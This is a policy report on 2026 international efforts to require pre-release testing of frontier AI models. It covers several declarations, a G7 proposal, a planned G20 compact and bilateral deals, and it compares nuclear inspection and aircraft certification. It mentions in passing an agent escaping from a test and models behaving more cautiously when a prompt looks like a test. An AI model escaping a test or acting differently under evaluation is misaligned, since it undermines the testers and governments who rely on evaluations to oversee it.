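Governments tried several times to reach a wider agreement in autumn 2026. Norway and Finland led an appeal for mandatory testing. France tried to set up a G7 group and then gathered signatures for a declaration in Paris, while Britain began preparing a compact for the G20. (The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies, and the EU also takes part. The G20 adds China, India and other large economies.) Britain also signed smaller agreements with individual countries. None of these obliges a government to test a model, share a result or let another country's testers see a model before release.

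### The Call for Control

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the first list of signatories, with leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, also signed. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*.

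The signatories want companies to adopt safety procedures that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

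Signing the Call commits a government to little. The Call is not binding, names no thresholds and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. The word "mandatory" appears in a request to companies, and no signatory promises to pass a law requiring testing.

The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign the Call. President Trump rejected worldwide control of AI at the UN the next day. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the Call lacks the two governments that could do most to enforce it. Stanciuc lists the other non-signatories without giving their reasons. France probably had no deep objection, because the declaration it sponsored in November cites the Call among the efforts that laid the groundwork for cooperation.

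### Britain's missing explanation

The British government has given no public reason for not signing the Call. Nation.Cymru asked the Cabinet Office for comment, but its article, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, included no reply. The article quoted Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, who wrote that Britain has special access to American models through AISI, and that this is partly why the government "will want to remain in lock step with the United States". Jones still saw no reason not to sign, and urged Britain to sign and then broker an agreement with Washington on how to apply the Call.

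The timing fits Jones's explanation, because Prime Minister Burnham was about to meet Trump for the first time. Burnham said he wanted to assure the president that Britain would look for a balance between stifling AI and releasing models without safeguards. But if Britain stayed out to protect AISI's access, this failed at first, since the White House's request to withhold models became public two days after the meeting. Outsiders can't tell whether signing would have made it harder for Britain to regain that access.

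Britain did explain why it refused to sign a different declaration, at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Downing Street said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. It denied that it was following the United States, according to The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*. The complaint about clarity would also apply to the Call, which defines neither the thresholds nor the institution. But that explanation came from an earlier prime minister, and Burnham's government has not repeated it.

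### France's G7 group

The G7 first discussed access to American models in June, days after the US export directive had cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The leaders considered a "trusted partners" scheme at their summit in Evian that would let countries or companies outside the US use advanced American models for cyber defence, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Von der Leyen argued that such access served both sides, because Europe and America use each other's technology and their financial systems are connected. The scheme had not given Britain dependable access by September.

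France then proposed a high-level G7 group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. Digital minister Anne Le Hénanff told the French Senate that she had sought commitments at two ministerial meetings, in September and October. She said the United States was not ready to join a statement with the other six countries and asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the proposed framework was vaguely defined and that the administration worried about needless bureaucracy. UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026) relays both accounts.

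The two accounts are compatible, since a government can find a plan vague and also prefer its own. The chair's statement that France issued after the meeting on 20 October, which the other members did not have to approve, gives the American complaint some support. It mentions the group only as an option, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese account of the meeting. The group would coordinate the G7's existing groups on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs rather than test models. But France wrote the statement after the Americans had resisted the plan, and the original proposal may have been more definite.

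If Le Hénanff is right that the other six members were ready to sign, Britain was willing to endorse a group for testing and for sharing information about incidents. Its absence from the Call would then have had more to do with the Call itself, or its timing, than with any objection to shared testing.

France intended to return to the talks in December, but there was no public result in the first days of the month. It has little time left, because by the usual rotation the United States takes over the G7 presidency in January, and Trump's task force is due to report around the start of February. After that, Washington will decide whether the idea stays on the agenda.

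### The Paris Call

On 9 November, without waiting for the G7, President Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, some by video link. The meeting ended with a "Paris Call for AI safety and security".

The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, using the work of the international network of testing institutes. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the evaluations would focus on cyberattacks, on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and on loss of control. Signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to build ways to shut them down.

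Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the declaration, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* also lists Japan among the first endorsers. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

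Burnham joined the meeting remotely and offered AISI's expertise. Downing Street's account, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), does not mention signing anything. The US Treasury secretary also took part, so the US government was at least willing to listen.

In signing the Paris Call, the companies that hold the models promised to let outsiders test them, a commitment the September appeal lacked. The French announcement set no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would fail without regulators to follow it up. Even with such regulators, France or Canada could not make OpenAI or Anthropic share a model against US orders.

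### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency. The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) gives the summit's dates as 27 and 28 November 2027.

The compact would have four "guardrails". The first is that people would keep control of AI and be able to step in when it goes wrong. The second is that developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly. The third is that independent experts could check how developers manage those risks. The fourth is that AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Only the third comes close to pre-release testing. Its wording in 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* leaves open whether the check happens before release, who does it and what follows from a bad result, so a government could accept it without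 changing anything.

The prime minister's plan follows the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed principles that each country then put into practice, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). The comparison makes the plan look somewhat more workable than it is. By 2008 the crisis had already hit most members, and each had regulators with authority over its own banks. Few G20 members have a frontier developer to regulate or a public body able to test a frontier model. But the method has the advantage of needing no treaty. The United States could carry out agreed principles through CAISI and its August framework, while the EU used the AI Act.

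Few people know what form the compact will take. The Greek news site enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, predicts that Burnham will avoid any substantial move when he takes over the presidency from Trump in Miami this month, and will begin private talks instead. A senior figure familiar with the discussions told Politico that Britain would need something close to a coalition of the willing.

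Britain therefore has to choose between a coalition of the willing, which could start early in 2027, and a compact covering the whole G20, which needs American consent. Without the United States, the coalition would have no authority over most of the developers. In September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, a view that WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* contrasts with Burnham's warnings.

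Britain can deliver one part of the plan alone. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and the institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the Miami meeting. A government with no testers of its own could learn a lot from AISI about designing tests and interpreting results. But AISI could not pass on a model that a developer had lent it.

### Agreements between two countries

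Canada and Britain renewed their 2024 partnership on AI security in October. They agreed to develop compatible standards so that each can recognise the other's security practices, and to regularly discuss what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them. They will also "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They can send each other sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). This is the most useful term because it gives the two governments a tested way to share findings they could not publish.

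Norway signed a looser statement with Britain on 12 November. AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, will share best practice on testing and knowledge of the risks of advanced systems. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that it creates no legal rights or obligations. But Norway is one of the two governments behind the Call for Control, so staying out of the Call did not prevent Britain from cooperating with it in practice.

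Britain's main new AI agreement with the United States in 2026 is about defence and gives AISI no right to test a model. On the day of Burnham's meeting with Trump, the two governments announced that a British defence taskforce and the Pentagon's AI office would work together to put AI into military use faster and protect critical infrastructure (The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*). The report about withheld models came two days later, which suggests that close defence ties do not by themselves protect a testing institute.

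After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a line for reporting incidents, Axios reported. Such a line could carry a warning about an agent that had escaped from a test. That would be valuable, but only after something had gone wrong.

These agreements are easier to reach than a G7 or G20 text because each side can leave out whatever the other dislikes. They also achieve less, because Britain, Canada and Norway can share everything they know about a model and still know very little if its American developer has not let any of them test it.

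### The case for each approach

The United States can argue for going first because it has power over the companies as well as jurisdiction. In June the US government held back models from two companies, and no other government has shown that it can do that. American companies also write much of the software that hospitals and banks abroad depend on, so patching a flaw early protects users in other countries too. It is also reasonable for Washington to wait for its task force before joining a G7 group, since it can hardly promise rules to six other governments before settling its own. The argument for going first is much weaker if the United States doesn't share what it learns, because allies can accept going second more easily than not being told the results.

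Britain's claim to be a technical broker rests on AISI. The institute is better funded than CAISI, and companies have less to fear from it than from a regulator such as the AI Office. Burnham adds that Britain has close ties with Washington, improving ones with Europe and a working dialogue with China. Jones thinks there is a "landing zone" in which governments make frontier testing compulsory without giving any company or country a competitive advantage, and a broker could look for it. But Britain has little to bargain with, and if it presses Washington too hard, it may lose the access that makes it useful as a broker.

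The EU can point out that its rules already exist. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, criticised the Call for Control on these grounds, arguing that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, whereas governments could already hold them liable under European law and laws against hacking (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). Companies can also read binding rules in advance and challenge them in court, and the rules apply to Chinese and American developers on the same terms. But the AI Act is weakest on models that a developer supplies only to American organisations, and enforcing it cannot oblige the US government to share anything.

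The EU has taken part in wider talks despite having its own law. Von der Leyen signed the Call, and Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said Brussels was pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN because incidents are often international and likely to recur, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

An international body would suit countries that have neither a frontier developer nor a testing institute. Kenya and Moldova signed the Call, and neither could hope to negotiate early access with OpenAI on its own. A shared body could test on behalf of all its members, and its findings would carry more weight in a dispute between the US and the EU than findings from either side. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has suggested a "technology stability" board. The name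 recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009. That board's members agree on standards, apply them through their own laws, and review each other's progress. A similar board for AI could begin work without a treaty, but it would have no inspectors.

Norwegian Prime Minister Støre wants a stronger institution, which he compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Ed Davey, the leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats, has also called for an agency modeled on the IAEA.

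### How far nuclear inspection is a guide

The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material, fit seals and cameras, and compare their findings with the state's records. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so it knows how large a discrepancy matters. If a state breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

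The inspectors work for an organisation that no single state controls, and they visit on a schedule that does not depend on product launches. Both features would be useful for AI. Inspections on a similar schedule could cover models that AI companies use internally for months, which tests tied to a release date miss.

Inspectors can detect stolen plutonium because less of it remains, but an inventory would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original would still be there. There is also no agreed quantity of hacking skill that corresponds to 8 kilograms of plutonium. Computing power is the nearest equivalent to nuclear material, because large data centres are hard to hide and inspectors could count the chips in them. An agency could therefore verify how much computing a company had used for training more easily than it could verify what the resulting model can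 do.

The political terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would be even harder to copy. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China. These states accept inspections only under voluntary agreements that exclude their military sites. An AI treaty with the same exemption would leave out the two countries that produce most frontier models. Inspections also do not guarantee compliance. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

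### How far aircraft certification is a guide

Aviation is a closer match for testing before release. The authority in the country that designs an aircraft examines the design against published standards and issues a type certificate. Authorities elsewhere then validate the certificate, which takes far less work than repeating the examination. Under an agreement between the US and the EU in force since 2011, each side largely accepts the other's approval on routine matters but reviews new or unusual features itself.

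The Boeing 737 MAX showed why the second authority needs the right to examine a product itself. American regulators had certified the aircraft after leaving much of the checking to Boeing, and regulators elsewhere had relied on their work. Two crashes killed 346 people. In March 2019 the European regulator suspended flights a day before the American one did, and it later carried out its own review before letting the aircraft return. An AI agreement could work the same way, with allies accepting most of an American test but keeping the right to examine a model's most dangerous abilities themselves.

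Certification requires a pass mark, though, and AI testers do not have one. A developer may also retrain a model within weeks, whereas an aircraft design stays fixed until the manufacturer applies to change it. Unlike aircraft, some models also behave more cautiously when a prompt looks like a test.

The largest difference is that banning an AI model protects a country much less than banning an aircraft does. A country can close its airspace to an aircraft it distrusts and so protect the people below, but a criminal abroad can still use a banned model to attack its hospitals. Each government therefore has an interest in how others test models, even those it keeps off its own market.

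### What a working agreement would have to contain

An agreement would first have to define which models it covers. The American threshold is secret and the EU's depends on computing power, so a single definition would take a long time to negotiate. The parties could avoid this by covering any model that exceeds the EU's computing threshold or that any party judges dangerous. The United States could then tell its allies that a model was covered without revealing the classified test. The agreement should also cover models that a company has used internally for a fixed period, perhaps three months, because otherwise a developer could avoid review by not releasing a model.

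Testers would then need a lawful way to share what they find. For company secrets, each developer could sign a standard clause that lets any party's testers pass findings to the others. Classified findings are harder to share. Britain and Canada can use Five Eyes channels, but the EU is not a member. It has had an agreement with the United States on protecting classified information since 2007, but American officials would still have to decide to release each finding, and the AI Office would need staff with clearance to read it. It would be quicker for the Americans to write an unclassified warning for each serious fault, giving the type of fault, the versions affected and whether the company had fixed it. The warning could leave out how the NSA found the fault, because allies don't need to know that to look for it.

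The US government would want something in return. AISI could offer its results and the work of its larger staff. The EU could share information that its law requires companies to provide, such as incident reports, where confidentiality rules allow. France and Canada could let American testers examine models from Mistral and Cohere before release. Countries without testers could contribute speakers of languages that the main institutes cover badly, which mattered in the joint exercises. If allies offered none of this, the agreement would amount to a request for American help.

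The simplest rule is for all testers to receive the same version of a model at once. Any head start should be limited to a fixed number of days. If the United States insists on testing cyber models first, the agreement could give it five days alone. The other testers would get access on day 6 unless the US government objected in writing. In a 30-day window, they could test until day 23, and all testers could spend the last seven days checking the developer's repairs. That would leave AISI 18 days, probably too few for full red teaming. The head start should not extend to biology and chemistry.

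Protection against sudden withdrawal would have to come from American export law, since the June directive overrode whatever the companies had agreed with foreign testers. The Commerce Department could issue a standing authorisation that names AISI, ENISA and the AI Office, so that a new restriction on foreigners would not automatically cut them off. It exempted "certain trusted partners" in June, so there is a precedent. The agreement could also require two weeks' notice and a written reason before anyone suspended a tester, unless there was evidence that the tester had leaked the model. A president could still cancel the authorisation unless Congress protected it by law, and even a treaty would allow parties to leave.

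The last element is a consequence for failure, which none of the autumn's declarations includes. A modest version would require a developer to fix any serious fault before launch or explain in writing to every party why it had not. Each government would then use whatever powers it had. Britain has no power over a launch, so its signature would mean more if Parliament first gave ministers the power to delay one.

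Governments could also break the agreement, by withholding a serious finding or cutting off another party's testers without notice. A government that did so could lose access to the others' results until it corrected the breach. That would be a weak sanction against the United States, which depends least on its allies' tests, but it would be stronger if AISI kept finding faults that American testers had missed.
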